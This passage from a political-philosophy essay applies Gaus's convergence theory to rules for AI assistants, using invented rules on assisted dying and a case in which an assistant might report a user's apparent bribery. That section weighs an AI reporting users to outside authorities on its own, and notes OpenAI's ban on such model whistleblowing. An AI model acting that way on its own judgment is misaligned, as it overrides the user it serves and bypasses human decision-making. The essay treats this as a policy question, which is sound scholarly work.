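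Bundling is sometimes legitimate, though. Gaus treats two issues as separate only if no Member of the Public's verdict on one depends on how the other is settled. A person may reasonably think that property rights are acceptable only alongside help for the poor, in which case she can't judge property rights alone. Similarly, Chi might accept H only if the assistant also gave users the number of a telephone line like hers, and she would then have to judge the two rules together.

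Andrew Lister points out that a single reasonable person can easily make it necessary to bundle policies. Two yes-or-no policies make four packages, which a person can rank in 24 ways. Her preference on each policy stays the same whatever happens with the other in only 8 of those rankings, and any of the remaining 16 is enough to require bundling. As the bundles grow, the alternative to accepting one gets closer to having no policies at all, and more packages become acceptable to everyone.

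A second possible baseline is unspecified behavior, where the assistant stays but the developer gives it no rule on the matter. This baseline gave the set {D, A}. Its weakness is that the lack of a rule doesn't settle how the assistant behaves. Ana preferred an erratic assistant to V because it wouldn't push people in one direction for long. If tests showed that the assistant volunteered the same verdict nine times out of ten without any rule, she would lose most of that reason, and V might pass. The developer also controls this baseline, and could train a default so obnoxious that almost any rule would look good by comparison. For Gaus, nobody sets the baseline, since people have their liberty before anyone proposes a rule.

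The third possibility is to let each user choose a setting, which is closest to the freedom people have without a rule. Suppose Ben prefers this to D because he could choose V for himself. Suppose also that Ana prefers it to A, because under A a tired or frightened user can get a machine's opinion on impulse, while a setting makes people decide in advance whether they want one. Ben's preference defeats D, and also H, which he ranks below D. Ana's defeats A, and also H and V, which she ranks below A, so no rule is left.

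| Baseline | Defeated rules | Eligible set |
|---|---|---|
| No deployed assistant | None | {D, A, V} |
| Unspecified behavior | V, by Ana | {D, A} |
| Each user's own setting | D and H, by Ben; A, H and V, by Ana | Empty |

The three people rank the four rules against one another in the same way throughout. Only the comparison changes.

Whether personal settings belong in the baseline is also debatable. A developer has to build the menu, decide what is on it and pick a default for people who never open it, so the arrangement is at least partly a rule. Suppose it is a fifth candidate, S, and unspecified behavior is the baseline. Ana, Ben and Chi all rank S above having no rule, though Chi ranks it below the other four rules because she couldn't tell her volunteers what a caller had heard from the assistant. The eligible set is then {D, A, S}. Personal settings are therefore eligible as a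 candidate, even though the set was empty when they were the baseline. Whether they can serve as a common rule is a further question.

For a rule on one topic in a system that people already use, the most defensible baseline is probably unspecified behavior, meaning what the assistant does when it has no rule. Comparing V with having no assistant gives V credit for the translations, and comparing D with personal settings assumes that everyone is already entitled to a customized assistant. But someone other than the developer would need to measure the unspecified behavior.

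### How objections add up

In the three-person example, one defeater was enough to remove V. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what could happen with a larger public. If there are ten candidate rules, and each distinct viewpoint has an independent 1 percent chance of rejecting any given rule, then a rule survives *n* viewpoints with probability 0.99 to the power *n*, and the expected number of survivors is ten times that.

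| Distinct viewpoints | Chance that a given rule survives | Expected survivors out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 9.7 |
| 100 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.07 |

With 500 viewpoints, there is a 94 percent chance that all ten rules fail. With a million viewpoints, one rule could be expected to survive only if the chance of its rejection from each viewpoint were about 2.3 in a million or lower.

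These results are too pessimistic in several ways. A billion users who judge the rules by the same standards count as only one viewpoint. Real viewpoints also overlap. If the 500 viewpoints belonged to 20 traditions, and the members of each tradition accepted or rejected a rule together, there would be only 20 independent chances of rejection, and about eight rules would survive. Objections may also concentrate on a few rules. An average rejection rate of 1 percent could come from one rule that 10 percent of viewpoints reject and nine rules that nobody rejects, and those nine would survive no matter how large the public was.

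Moderate idealization helps too. If it corrected the mistakes behind half of all rejections, the rejection rate would fall to 0.5 percent, and the expected number of rules that none of 500 independent viewpoints reject would rise from 0.07 to 0.8. The set of acceptable rules still tends to empty as independent viewpoints are added. The hopeful cases are those where some rules give nobody a good reason to reject them.

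### Whether convergence theories justify too little

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that theories like Gaus's lead to anarchy, meaning that no rule is legitimate. In Schultz-Bergin's reconstruction of his argument in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* (2021), moderately idealized people still disagree about everything, and nothing can be justified to people who disagree about everything.

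Schultz-Bergin rejects both premises, and answers the second with an example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Aly is vegan, Barry wants steak and Chris mainly wants company. Aly and Barry may each insist on a favorite, but rejecting a restaurant in the relevant sense means preferring no dinner together to eating there. Aly might give up the dinner to avoid a restaurant that serves exotic meats. She has no reason to give it up to avoid an Indian restaurant where half the menu is vegan, even if she would have liked the new vegan place better. Against the first premise, Schultz-Bergin argues that people who disagree about nearly everything still see themselves as agents who act on their own deliberations. This gives all of them some reason to want basic freedoms and the means to use them.

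If the restaurant story is right, people reject rules much less often than ordinary political arguments suggest. People who say they will never accept a rule are often bargaining and would accept it if the alternative were no rule.

How much this helps depends on what a person gives up by rejecting a rule. A libertarian who rejects every system of property that includes welfare is left with no protection for his property. If Ana rejects V, she loses only some predictability on one topic and keeps everything else the assistant offers, so a fairly modest reason can be enough for her to reject it.

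Schultz-Bergin also limits the defense to core liberal institutions, such as basic rights, and accepts that an unusual objector may defeat more specific policies. Dave, the example, thinks that unrelated men and women should not mix in public. He can accept freedom of association because it lets him live among people who agree with him. But he might defeat paid parental leave if its only justification were sexual equality. A rule about how a chatbot discusses assisted dying is more like parental leave than freedom of association.

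As Iverson describes, Gaus can also keep a rule that some people reject by exempting them from it. An AI system can do this more easily than a legislature can, since it can follow D with one user and V with another. Exemption works for a person who objects to what a rule does to her, but it wouldn't satisfy Ana, who objects to the pressure that V puts on the consciences of millions of other people.

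Other critics object that theories like Gaus's accept too much. In *The welfare-convergence dilemma*, Li and Wong (2025) distinguish this indeterminacy objection from the anarchy objection. They agree that people would make concessions to avoid anarchy, but think these concessions leave too many options. In their example, three people rank four principles for distributing wealth. Two principles fail, while social insurance and John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequality only where it benefits the worst-off, both remain. Li and Wong see this as a defect because they want to know whether the theory supports social insurance in particular. For Gaus, the result is a success because his argument about chance requires more than one principle to remain.

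The two objections are compatible, since they can apply to different rules. People will accept many alternatives when life without a rule is terrible, as it would be without any system of property, so the set of acceptable rules will be large. If having no rule is only inconvenient, even a weak reason can defeat a proposal, and the set may be empty. Many AI behavior rules probably belong to the second group, because few people would suffer much if an assistant handled one kind of question unpredictably.

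A theorist could try to fill an empty set by idealizing people more. Li and Wong consider this for social insurance, which all Members of the Public would accept if the theorist gave them a suitable attitude to risk. But the Members would then represent a narrower range of real people, and convergence theorists recommend their view because it respects diversity. A developer could likewise make V eligible by idealizing away Ana's belief about conscience. V would then be acceptable to an imaginary person who otherwise resembled Ana, but Ana herself would still have her reason to reject it.

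### Disagreement about what is eligible

Even if an AI behavior rule is in the eligible set, Ana, Ben and Chi might disagree about whether it is. Ben could compare the rules with having no assistant and conclude that V is eligible. Chi could compare them with unspecified behavior and exclude V. Ana could compare them with personal settings and conclude that no rule is justified. All three would be applying Gaus's test, and none would have made an obvious mistake.

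Andrew Lister argues that such disagreement is unavoidable. To apply the test, people have to decide which issues to bundle and whose rankings count as reasonable. If they think coercion is what needs justifying, as many theorists do when they discuss laws, they also have to measure it, which is harder than counting prohibitions. For example, a state might ban watering lawns but leave neighbors free to turn off each other's sprinklers. If it then bans touching a neighbor's sprinkler, it has two prohibitions instead of one, but homeowners are less exposed to interference. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the state has become more coercive.

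Andrew Lister thinks that this disagreement matters more for authority than for justice. People can disagree about what justice requires while each supports the laws she thinks are just. But they need a test of authority to settle which rules to obey when they disagree, and it can't do this if they disagree just as much about its results. If each person must obey only the rules she reasonably judges eligible, few rules will bind everyone. Lister concludes that public justification can be an ideal for decision-makers, but not a condition for a rule to have authority. On his view, a developer could still aim for rules that everyone can accept, but it couldn't tell Ben that D binds him because D is in the eligible set.

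Billingham's *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* sets out the philosopher Steven Wall's objection that theories like Gaus's defeat themselves. Gaus thinks it is authoritarian to impose a moral view on people who reasonably reject it, but some people reasonably reject his own principle of public justification. Wall argues that the principle must therefore pass its own test, since exempting it would impose a disputed view in the way Gaus condemns. But if the principle has to pass that test, hardly any laws will be justified.

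Billingham replies that the principle applies to coercive laws and isn't one itself, so it doesn't have to pass its own test. A harder problem is that people who share the principle can disagree about which laws pass. Suppose a law requires car owners to fit an emissions-reducing device. Becky thinks everyone has sufficient reason to accept the law, because moderately idealized people would accept the scientific evidence for it. Colin thinks she has credited people with more knowledge than they could be expected to acquire, and on his version of the test, some of them have good reason to reject the law. If a society enacts only the laws that pass every reasonable person's version of the test, it will enact very few. But if it follows Becky's version, it seems to override Colin's judgment.

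Billingham thinks that the society should follow the correct version, even if some people reject it. On his account, Becky isn't imposing her values on Colin, because she claims that his own values give him reason to accept the law. A convergence theory requires respect for people's evaluative standards, but not for their opinions about what public justification is. The law has to be in the eligible set, whether or not everyone agrees that it is. He compares this to the view, held by many philosophers, that a law is legitimate if everyone has freely consented to it, even though nobody has consented to the theory that consent makes laws legitimate.

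Billingham also raises a difficulty for his own reply. Denise believes that a respectable amount of good reasoning would make everyone a Christian, so she thinks a law enforcing Christian morality passes the test. She can dismiss Becky's objection just as Becky dismissed Colin's. Billingham answers that there is a truth about how much to idealize people, and that Denise is wrong about it. He is probably right about Denise, but this doesn't give Becky a way to check whether she is making a smaller version of the same mistake.

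If Billingham is right, Wall's objection does not defeat the inheritance claim, which requires D to be in the eligible set but does not require anyone to know that it is. Billingham also replies to Andrew Lister that people may have a duty to obey laws they wrongly believe to be unjustified, and that every theory of legitimacy faces disputes about how to apply it. But a developer that tells Ben that D is publicly justified is making a claim about Ben's reasons and needs evidence for it. The developer also has an interest in the answer, because the more it idealizes its users, the fewer of their objections it has to take seriously.

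### What a developer could find out

Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Critics have used this argument against Gaus. To identify the eligible set, someone would need to know how every person would judge each rule by their own evaluative standards after a respectable amount of reasoning. Even Ana may not know how she would rank H against unspecified behavior until she has lived with both.

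Gaus can reply that nobody has to identify the whole set in advance. Schultz-Bergin mentions what Gaus calls the testing conception of public justification, which asks whether an existing social norm is acceptable. People who live under a norm can learn whether they can endorse it, and widespread evasion or resentment would suggest that many of them can't.

This reply is weaker for AI behavior rules. A person who rejects her friends' norm about borrowed books can stop following it, and they will notice, but Ana can't make the assistant stop following V. She can stop using the assistant, but if she keeps using it, this shows only that she prefers an assistant with V to no assistant. The number of people who keep using a product is therefore evidence only about whether its rules pass under the first baseline, and almost any rule does.

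A survey could use a better baseline, but it would have to describe what the assistant does without a rule and then ask whether the respondent would rather have D. Asking which rule people like best wouldn't show which rules they accept, since Ben prefers A to D but accepts both.

Even with a well-designed survey, it would be hard to establish that nobody objects. Suppose a developer questioned 1,000 users at random and none of them ranked D below the baseline. The developer could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of all users do. With a billion users, that could still mean about 3 million objectors. If one user in 100,000 held a particular viewpoint, the sample would have only about a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

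Larger samples would reduce this problem, but respondents would still report their actual opinions, and Gaus's test concerns what they would think after reasoning well. Someone would have to decide which objections rest on mistakes. Having a language model play a large number of Members of the Public and rank the rules wouldn't avoid that decision. Billingham argues that Members recognize, by construction, exactly the reasons that the theorist's standard of idealization gives them. Denise's standard, for example, would make all the Members Christians. The simulation would likewise only work out the consequences of whatever standard the developer had built into it.

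Actual objections are more useful, because one well-founded defeater is enough to exclude V, while no number of approvals can prove that D has none. Billingham recommends that people who think a law is justified consult those who disagree, and he treats their complaints as strong evidence that someone has misapplied idealization. A developer could follow this advice by looking for objectors in small communities that a random sample would miss, perhaps as part of the public-input exercises that some developers run. It could give them the relevant facts, explain what the assistant does without a rule, and ask whether they still object. If Ana still rejected V, the developer would have good evidence that V is ineligible. If a long search found no comparable objection to D, the developer would have some reason to treat D as eligible, though one new objector could still show that it isn't.

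## Whether people need to share one rule for AI systems

Suppose a long search found no sound objection to D, under which the assistant sets out the main views on a moral question, or to A, under which it gives a contestable view to anyone who asks. Even if both rules were eligible, the accidental selection of D could give it authority over Ben only if step 3 of Gaus's argument held for him. That step requires Ben to have more reason to follow an eligible rule that others share than to keep a favorite that nobody else shares. This was plausible for a rule about photographs, but a rule for his own chatbot could be useful to him even if nobody else had it.

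### What kind of rule it is

Gaus's principle concerns demands that people make on one another under rules that each of them has reason to internalize. But nobody internalizes D; the assistant follows it because a developer trained it to. If the assistant breaks D, Ana has no reason to feel guilty.

Gaus also applies public justification to coercive law. In the *Précis*, he says that a free political order requires the state's force but is also seriously threatened by it, and he expects a justified order to use that force sparingly. An AI behavior rule therefore falls under his theory to the extent that its effects on people resemble those of a moral demand or a coercive law.

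Steingrüber and Baum (2025) don't discuss Gaus in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, but they draw a useful distinction between authority, coercive power and influence. Authority is the ability to issue commands that give others real reasons to act, as teachers can with pupils. Coercive power is the ability to restrict what others are free to do, as police officers can. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed restricts its passenger without commanding her to slow down. Influence changes what a person believes or wants but leaves her options as they were.

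The most familiar effect of an AI rule is that an assistant refuses a request. In Steingrüber and Baum's example, a shopping assistant refuses on moral grounds to buy meat. They argue that if anyone coerces the shopper, it is whoever chose the rule, with the machine only as the means, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what she can do with her bank account. But whether this is coercion depends on the shopper's alternatives. If she can easily buy meat herself or use another assistant, she is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket, but she may be coerced if that assistant has become the standard way to shop.

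This is a broad notion of coercion. According to Matthew Lister, Gaus starts with a narrower one, threats against a person's body, because he thinks a fuller account would have to assume property rights he hasn't yet justified. A company that withholds help doesn't threaten anyone, so under the narrower notion a refusal would probably be coercive only if the user were already entitled to the help. Under either notion, H, the rule that the assistant refuses to discuss assisted dying, doesn't coerce Ben as long as he can ask elsewhere.

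D, A and V mostly differ in how they influence users through what the assistant says. Ben can disregard a verdict he didn't ask for. Lister notes that Gaus puts deception close to coercion because both subvert a person's agency. An assistant that hid one side of a question while claiming to be balanced would therefore be doing something worse than influencing Ben. Open influence can also matter a great deal when it is widespread. Abiri (2026) points out in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that search engines affect what people can find out about voting and public health. But Gaus's principle is about claims on people's obedience, and influence doesn't give anyone such a claim on Ben.

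An assistant can also act on people who never chose to use it. If it has access to Ben's email, it can write to his landlord or haggle with a seller. *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's published account of how it wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes the people Claude works for from others whose interests it should still consider. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for the models behind ChatGPT, favors actions that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. Most actions that affect non-users are neither commands nor coercion, and are already covered by the ordinary rules about how Ben may treat his landlord or a seller. A report to the police is different because officers may use force in response.

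Finally, employers and governments can build an assistant's rules into their own decisions. A job applicant or benefit claimant is then subject to the institution's authority, which a government backs with coercion. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt 2024) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that calculates risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. Judges who relied on the scores gave Northpointe, the program's developer, some influence over who stayed in jail. Of the four effects, this one is closest to what Gaus had in mind. If a trained rule about how to summarize evidence affects who is detained, the rule needs the same justification as the law it helps to apply.

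### Whether a product needs public justification

Many people would say that Ben is just a customer, and that anyone who dislikes D can buy a different product. Gaus's theory offers an argument for this view. He includes private property among the "jurisdictional rights", which give each person a sphere where her own judgment settles what others have reason to do. A developer could claim that its assistant's behavior falls within its own sphere, just as a bookshop can choose its stock without justifying the choice to every reader in town.

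OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models wide latitude, partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers in an open market. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a related argument about public institutions by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. He holds that AI creates no new need for legitimation, either because institutions use it within systems that are already coercive or because it doesn't make their coercion more pervasive.

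Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an already legitimate power doesn't need to be legitimated again. A company that may lawfully hire and fire people doesn't need a new mandate each time it changes its software. But they reply to Himmelreich that automation can bring a new party into a decision, or change the kind of power an existing party has, and that the resulting relationship needs its own justification. For example, they worry that GOV.UK Chat, a trial chatbot that used ChatGPT to answer questions about British government websites, gave OpenAI control over the public's access to government services. A citizen who dislikes the chatbot's rules can't turn to another government for answers about her taxes. She can still read the web pages herself, but only while the government maintains them and she can understand them.

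The product view thus depends on how hard it is to leave. Leaving gets harder for Ana if her mother's clinic, her employer and her bank all start to use the same assistant. And leaving is pointless if every other assistant follows the same rule, which is why Steingrüber and Baum recommend safeguards against both AI monopolies and systems that are too uniformly aligned. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology like basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to keep the number of unchangeable rules small. The more accurate that prediction is, the less the option to leave will protect users.

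Abiri goes further and argues that AI developers already govern. In his view, the "constitutions" they write for their models set conditions on speech and access around the world, and good internal procedures can't make up for the lack of public authorship. But Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that people believe a power is exercised rightfully. Gaus instead asks whether people have sufficient reason to accept a rule. The public might distrust a company whose rule everyone has sufficient reason to accept, or trust one whose rule would fail Gaus's test. Abiri's argument is therefore better evidence that people will treat developers as rule-makers than that Gaus's condition applies to them.

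The product view is sound for an ordinary app with real competitors, but much weaker for an assistant that people need to see a doctor or claim a pension. Where the view fails, the rule needs a justification, but that doesn't mean everyone needs the same rule, since even a monopoly could offer a different setting to every customer.

### What people gain from sharing a rule

In Gaus's game with nine players, a rule that nobody else follows is worth nothing, because the point of a rule of social morality is that people can hold one another to it. An AI rule can keep most of its value even if nobody else's assistant follows it. Suppose that, for his own conversations, Ben values A at 8 and D at 6. Let *g* be what he gains when everyone else's assistant follows the same rule as his. D is worth 6 + *g* to him if everyone shares it, and A is worth 8 if only his assistant follows it, so step 3 is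 true of Ben only if *g* is greater than 2. D binds everyone by Gaus's argument only if the corresponding condition holds for each person who would prefer another rule.

One possible source of *g* is predictability. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends default rules partly on the ground that they let people predict what a model will do without writing instructions for every case. But Ben only needs to predict his own assistant, and a stable personal setting would let him do that. Chi has a better reason to want a common rule, because she has to tell the volunteers on her telephone line what a caller may have heard. Her problem could be partly solved without one if the assistant stated which setting it was using and the caller passed that on.

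A shared document also doesn't guarantee predictable behavior. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, which it usually writes to describe behavior up to about three months ahead. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment in Claude to giving it strict rules, and accepts that this makes Claude somewhat less predictable. Users who share a published AI rule still have to find out how closely the model follows it, whereas people who share a norm about photographs can watch one another comply.

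Accountability is a more promising reason for people to share one rule. If Ben alone had a certain rule, he would have trouble showing that a bad answer was a malfunction. When many people have the same published rule, they can compare answers, journalists can test the assistant on everyone's behalf, and the developer can't easily claim that it intended the behavior all along. OpenAI similarly says that a clear public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. Each additional user might notice a violation, so the benefit grows with numbers, but it levels off long before everyone has the same rule. If 300 million users split evenly among D, A and V, each rule would still have 100 million people who could catch the assistant breaking it.

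For some rules, *g* could be negative. Suppose everyone's assistant follows A and gives much the same opinion on assisted dying. Ana minds this more as the number of users grows, because she worries about one machine influencing many people's consciences. Ben might mind too if he values hearing from friends who reached their opinions in different ways. OpenAI recognizes a related danger when it tells its models not to avoid topics in a way that could, at scale, shut some viewpoints out of public life. People who value variety have less reason to follow a rule as more people share it, which is the opposite of what Gaus's argument requires.

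The remaining consideration, effects on third parties, gives people the strongest reason to want a common rule, but these effects work differently from the returns in Gaus's game. Ana may care a great deal about what Ben's assistant does to her without caring whether her own assistant follows the same rule. These effects support step 3 directly only if other people's use of a rule gives her more reason to use it herself.

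### Letting each person choose

Gaus thought that people with deep disagreements often don't need a common answer. In the *Précis*, he calls jurisdictional rights one of the most important innovations in modern moral life. These rights give each person a sphere in which her own evaluative standards have public standing, so people don't all have to agree about the right thing to do. People with different religions, for example, can live together without settling which religion is true. Lister mentions private property, privacy and freedom of association as Gaus's examples of such rights.

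This device suits the choice between D and A well, although Gaus developed it for relations between persons and never applied it to software. Ana can set her assistant to D and Ben can set his to A. They don't have to agree on whether an adviser should keep its opinions to itself, and neither has to live with the other's answer. Ana still cares somewhat about Ben's choice because of her worry about conscience, but she prefers personal settings to A for everyone.

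A question about assisted dying can belong to Ben's sphere even though his dying relative has the most at stake. The assistant's answer affects the relative only through what Ben then decides to do, and the law and ordinary morality already govern that. If the assistant contacted the relative's doctor by itself, the effect would no longer depend on Ben's decision. As a rough test, a user can reasonably control a setting alone if it affects other people only through her own later choices. The test isn't perfect, since a persuasive assistant could leave a frightened user with little real choice. It also works badly for children, whose spheres are smaller. OpenAI added separate principles for users under 18 to the *Model Spec* in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

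Personal settings still need a common rule about who decides. Ben's choice of A is secure only if the developer, and any business whose app he uses, respects his right to make it. Step 3 is more plausible for this rule, because a right that only Ben recognized would be useless to him. That doesn't mean Ben has to share D or A with anyone.

This affects what an accidental selection can justify. If a stray settings file puts D in force for everyone, Ben still has reason to accept D over unspecified behavior. But he lacks the further reason he would have in Gaus's game, where he would lose the benefits of a common rule by insisting on A. A developer might answer that several settings cost more to build and test than one, and this could be a good reason to offer only D. But the developer would have to support that argument with cost figures, and the number of people who already use D would not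 strengthen it.

### When an assistant reports a user

Suppose Ben runs a small building firm and uses an assistant for his accounts. The assistant finds payments that look like bribes to a safety inspector. Under rule N, it tells only Ben. Under rule R, it also notifies an outside authority.

Ben can't be the only one to decide this setting, because it affects people who have no access to it. If the payments are bribes, the people who live in his buildings may be in danger. If they repay a family loan to a cousin with the same name as the inspector, an innocent official may face an investigation. A right to choose the setting would give Ben authority over these people's affairs as well as his own.

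A personal setting would also defeat the purpose of R. People who pay bribes would turn reporting off, so most of the reports would come from users with nothing to hide, and many of those reports would be mistakes. Ana, who values confidentiality and prefers N, would face mistaken reports from other people's assistants. Chi, who wants serious wrongdoing caught and prefers R, would see little of it caught. Both could reasonably rank a personal setting below either rule applied to everyone. Ana could accept R over a personal setting because R would at least give her some protection from real wrongdoers along with the mistaken reports.

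So there is a good case that each of them has more reason to accept a common rule, even the other's favorite, than to let everyone choose. In the photograph game, nobody wanted to depart alone from a rule that everyone else followed, but here even a supporter of R would be tempted to. Suppose Chi values R for everyone at 3 and N for everyone at 2. She would get 4 if other people's assistants reported and hers didn't, and 0 if only hers did. She does better by turning reporting off, whatever the others choose.

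The *Précis* describes situations of this kind, in which everyone benefits from cooperation but is tempted to cheat, and Gaus argues that instrumental reasoning alone can't solve them. According to Lister, Gaus's solution is a society of "rule-following punishers", who keep to a rule even when breaking it would benefit them and punish those who break it. But other people would rarely know if Chi had changed a setting on her own assistant, so they couldn't blame her for it, and somebody has to set the rule for her. Gradual convergence, as in the photograph game, can't put R in force, because people who adjusted their own settings would drift toward N.

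Ordinary increasing returns might appear in one place, the authority's handling of reports. If only one developer's assistant sent reports, the authority would have no procedure for checking them. If many assistants did, it could train staff and learn to recognize typical errors, and each further developer that adopted R would get more use out of it. Developers also have a reason to want their rivals under the same rule, because otherwise Ben could move his accounts to an assistant that doesn't send reports. The freedom to switch would therefore undermine R, although it protects Ben from a rule such as H.

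Chance can decide between N and R only if both are eligible, which may well not be the case. In a country whose police jail the government's critics, a dissident has a very strong reason to rank R below unspecified behavior, and her defeater removes R from the eligible set. A narrower version of R, limited to imminent danger and to an authority that courts can check, might remain eligible in some countries but not others. A user who cares only about the privacy of his own records may also prefer the patchwork to R. If his preference withstood moderate idealization, the claim that everyone has more reason to accept a common rule would be false of him, and R would need some other justification.

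### What users and businesses can change

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents already separate adjustable rules from fixed ones. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI gives each instruction one of five levels of authority.

| Level | Who can set the rule aside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | No user, business or system message | The assistant must not take up whistleblowing as a goal of its own |
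| System | OpenAI, by a system message | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | A mathematics tutor gives hints and no full solutions |
| User | The business or the user, by explicit instruction | The assistant keeps an objective point of view |
| Guideline | The business or the user, even by implication | The assistant avoids swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |

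OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a further revision in August 2026. They list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, a new section on capabilities and limits, and some unspecified small edits. None of the specified changes affects the levels of authority or the rule on whistleblowing.

A rule like D would fit among the user-level defaults. OpenAI lets users steer a model's point of view, but it wants the model to depart from objectivity only on explicit instruction, so that it doesn't drift unnoticed. Ben could therefore ask for a franker adviser. But if he was using another company's app, that company could forbid it, because its instructions outrank his. The company would then decide how large his sphere was, although OpenAI notes that users can always turn to its own consumer products.

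Anthropic arranges permissions in similar layers. It lets "operators", the businesses and individuals that build on Claude, change or restrict Claude's default behavior within limits Anthropic sets, and users can adjust it further within the operators' limits. For example, an operator can stop users from changing the language Claude responds in. But operators cannot override certain user entitlements, and Anthropic also keeps a short list of things Claude should never do for anyone.

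OpenAI's rule on reporting is close to N. At the root level, the company forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, and it gives whistleblowing as an example. But the company itself monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Ben's bribes probably wouldn't qualify unless one of his buildings was in danger. So the rule that applies to users combines N for the models with a narrow form of R for the company's staff.

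A rule can be fixed for reasons unrelated to sharing. OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company, which would rule out talking a user with little money into a paid plan she doesn't need. Ana benefits from this rule in her own conversations whether or not Ben has it in his. OpenAI has to fix it because the company would otherwise have an interest in breaking it. The root level therefore includes rules that people don't need to share.

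The list would also leave out rules that only a particular group needs to share. In OpenAI's example of the tutor, a student asks for the full solution and the assistant keeps giving hints. If one student in a class could switch this off, the teacher could no longer judge from her homework what she had learned, and her classmates could fairly complain about her marks. The class needs one rule, but another school can have a different one. An agency that uses an assistant to summarize benefits claims also needs a single rule of its own. Two people with identical facts should not get different results because their caseworkers chose different settings.

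Step 3 therefore fails for rules like D and A, whose effects mostly stay within a person's own conversations. It is much more plausible for rules about how assistants act toward people outside the conversation, and for rules that schools, employers and states build into decisions about many people at once. Even there, it holds in a weaker form than in Gaus's game. People have good reason to accept a common rule over a patchwork, but many would still exempt themselves if they could, so somebody has to enforce it. Unlike Gaus's nine players, users can't change a root-level rule, however many want to, so OpenAI's ban on whistleblowing by its models is in force because the company decided on it.

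## Whether an unfair history defeats the selected rule

In the nine-person game, a coin toss left person I with M2, the rule about photographs that she liked least. Nobody intended that result. Suppose instead that person A, who likes M2 best, employs most of the town and dismisses anyone who follows M1. The others give in, and the dismissals stop once everyone follows M2. People now behave exactly as they did after the coin toss, and each of them values the two rules as much as before. According to step 6 of Gaus's argument, how people came to follow a rule does not matter, so M2 has the same authority over person I in both cases.

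### The demands Gaus rejects

Gaus concedes in *The Order of Public Reason* that "many of our current rules were simply imposed on society by the powerful", a line that Ganghof quotes. According to Ganghof, Gaus considers and rejects two demands for fairness that Members of the Public might make. Ganghof doesn't report Gaus's reasons, so the ones below are reconstructions from the rest of the theory.

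If a rule needed a perfectly fair history to be justified, hardly any old rule would qualify, not even the rules about promises and property that people most need. Members who insisted on such a history would lose rules that each of them ranks well above having no rule. They would also need to know how each rule had spread, and nobody can trace how people came to keep promises.

The other demand, which Gaus calls "meta-fairness", is about results, and requires the rules that social evolution produces to satisfy each person's evaluative standards fairly. Suppose the nine people also need a rule about borrowed books, with the same numbers as for photographs. The table shows the totals for three of them if both rules go the way person A likes, and if only the photograph rule does.

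| Person | Both matters go A's way | One matter goes each way |
|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 96 |
| E | 96 | 96 |
| I | 32 | 96 |

All nine people get 96 if the matters split. These equal totals support splitting them only if there is a common scale for weighing person A's gains against person I's losses, an assumption Gaus rejects. Even with such a scale, people could disagree about what a fair result was. Some would want equal totals, while others would want to give more to people who care more, or only to guarantee everyone a minimum. A norm of meta-fairness would then need the same justification to everyone as the rules it was supposed to correct.

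Ganghof isn't impressed that Gaus can reject demands for a perfect history or an equal share, because he finds both demands extreme and implausible. Person I doesn't have to make either one. She can accept that she will lose some coin tosses and still object to M2 because person A forced it on her.

### Force as a reason against a rule

Ganghof suggests that fairness concerns could be part of some people's utility functions, the numbers that represent how they rank outcomes. These people would rank a rule lower because of its coercive history, perhaps low enough to remove it from the eligible set. He notes that Gaus dismisses this possibility, again without giving a reason.

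In the game, sharing M2 with the other eight is worth 16 to person I. Let having no rule be worth 0, and let *h* be how much the dismissals reduce M2's value to her, judged by her own standards. She still has sufficient reason to accept M2 if *h* is less than 16, but not if it is 20. Person B, who gets 72 from M2, could accept it with a much larger *h*. So a bad history is most likely to defeat a rule by leaving the people who gain least from its content without sufficient reason to accept it. These are often the people force was used against, since the powerful tend to impose rules that suit themselves.

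There is good evidence that people care about how an outcome came about, even when they have to give something up for it. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). One player chose between two ways of dividing ten points, and the other could accept the division or leave both of them with nothing. When the first player could have divided the points evenly but kept eight, about 44 percent of the second players rejected the offer. When the first player had no alternative to keeping eight, only about 18 percent did, though the offer was still two points. The players aren't Members of the Public, but it is hard to identify a mistake in their reasoning that moderate idealization would have to correct.

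Gaus seems to leave room for complaints about a rule's history. In the *Précis*, he writes that ordinary people deny a rule's authority when they reject it as a taboo, a superstition or the result of "oppressive tradition". But a woman who rejects a rule that wives must obey their husbands may think the rule is oppressive now, and mention tradition only to explain how it survived. In that case she would still reject the rule if it had a better origin. Person I's complaint does depend on history, because she would have accepted M2 after a coin toss.

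### The dilemma for convergence theorists

Gaus requires only that a defeater be intelligible to others, and the complaint "they forced this on us" easily meets that requirement. An atheist probably finds it easier to understand than Ana's religious objection to unrequested verdicts. So Gaus must either let person I's complaint affect her ranking of M2 or explain why it can't.

If the complaint counts, step 6 is false as it stands, because M2 could be eligible after a coin toss and ineligible after a campaign of dismissals, with the same content and the same number of followers. The inheritance claim would then hold only for histories that nobody has sufficient reason to reject. Gaus already says that a rule fails if anyone has sufficient reason to reject it, but the restricted claim also implies that a rule can be justified without a history that gives anyone a reason to prefer it, as when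 M2 is selected by a coin toss.

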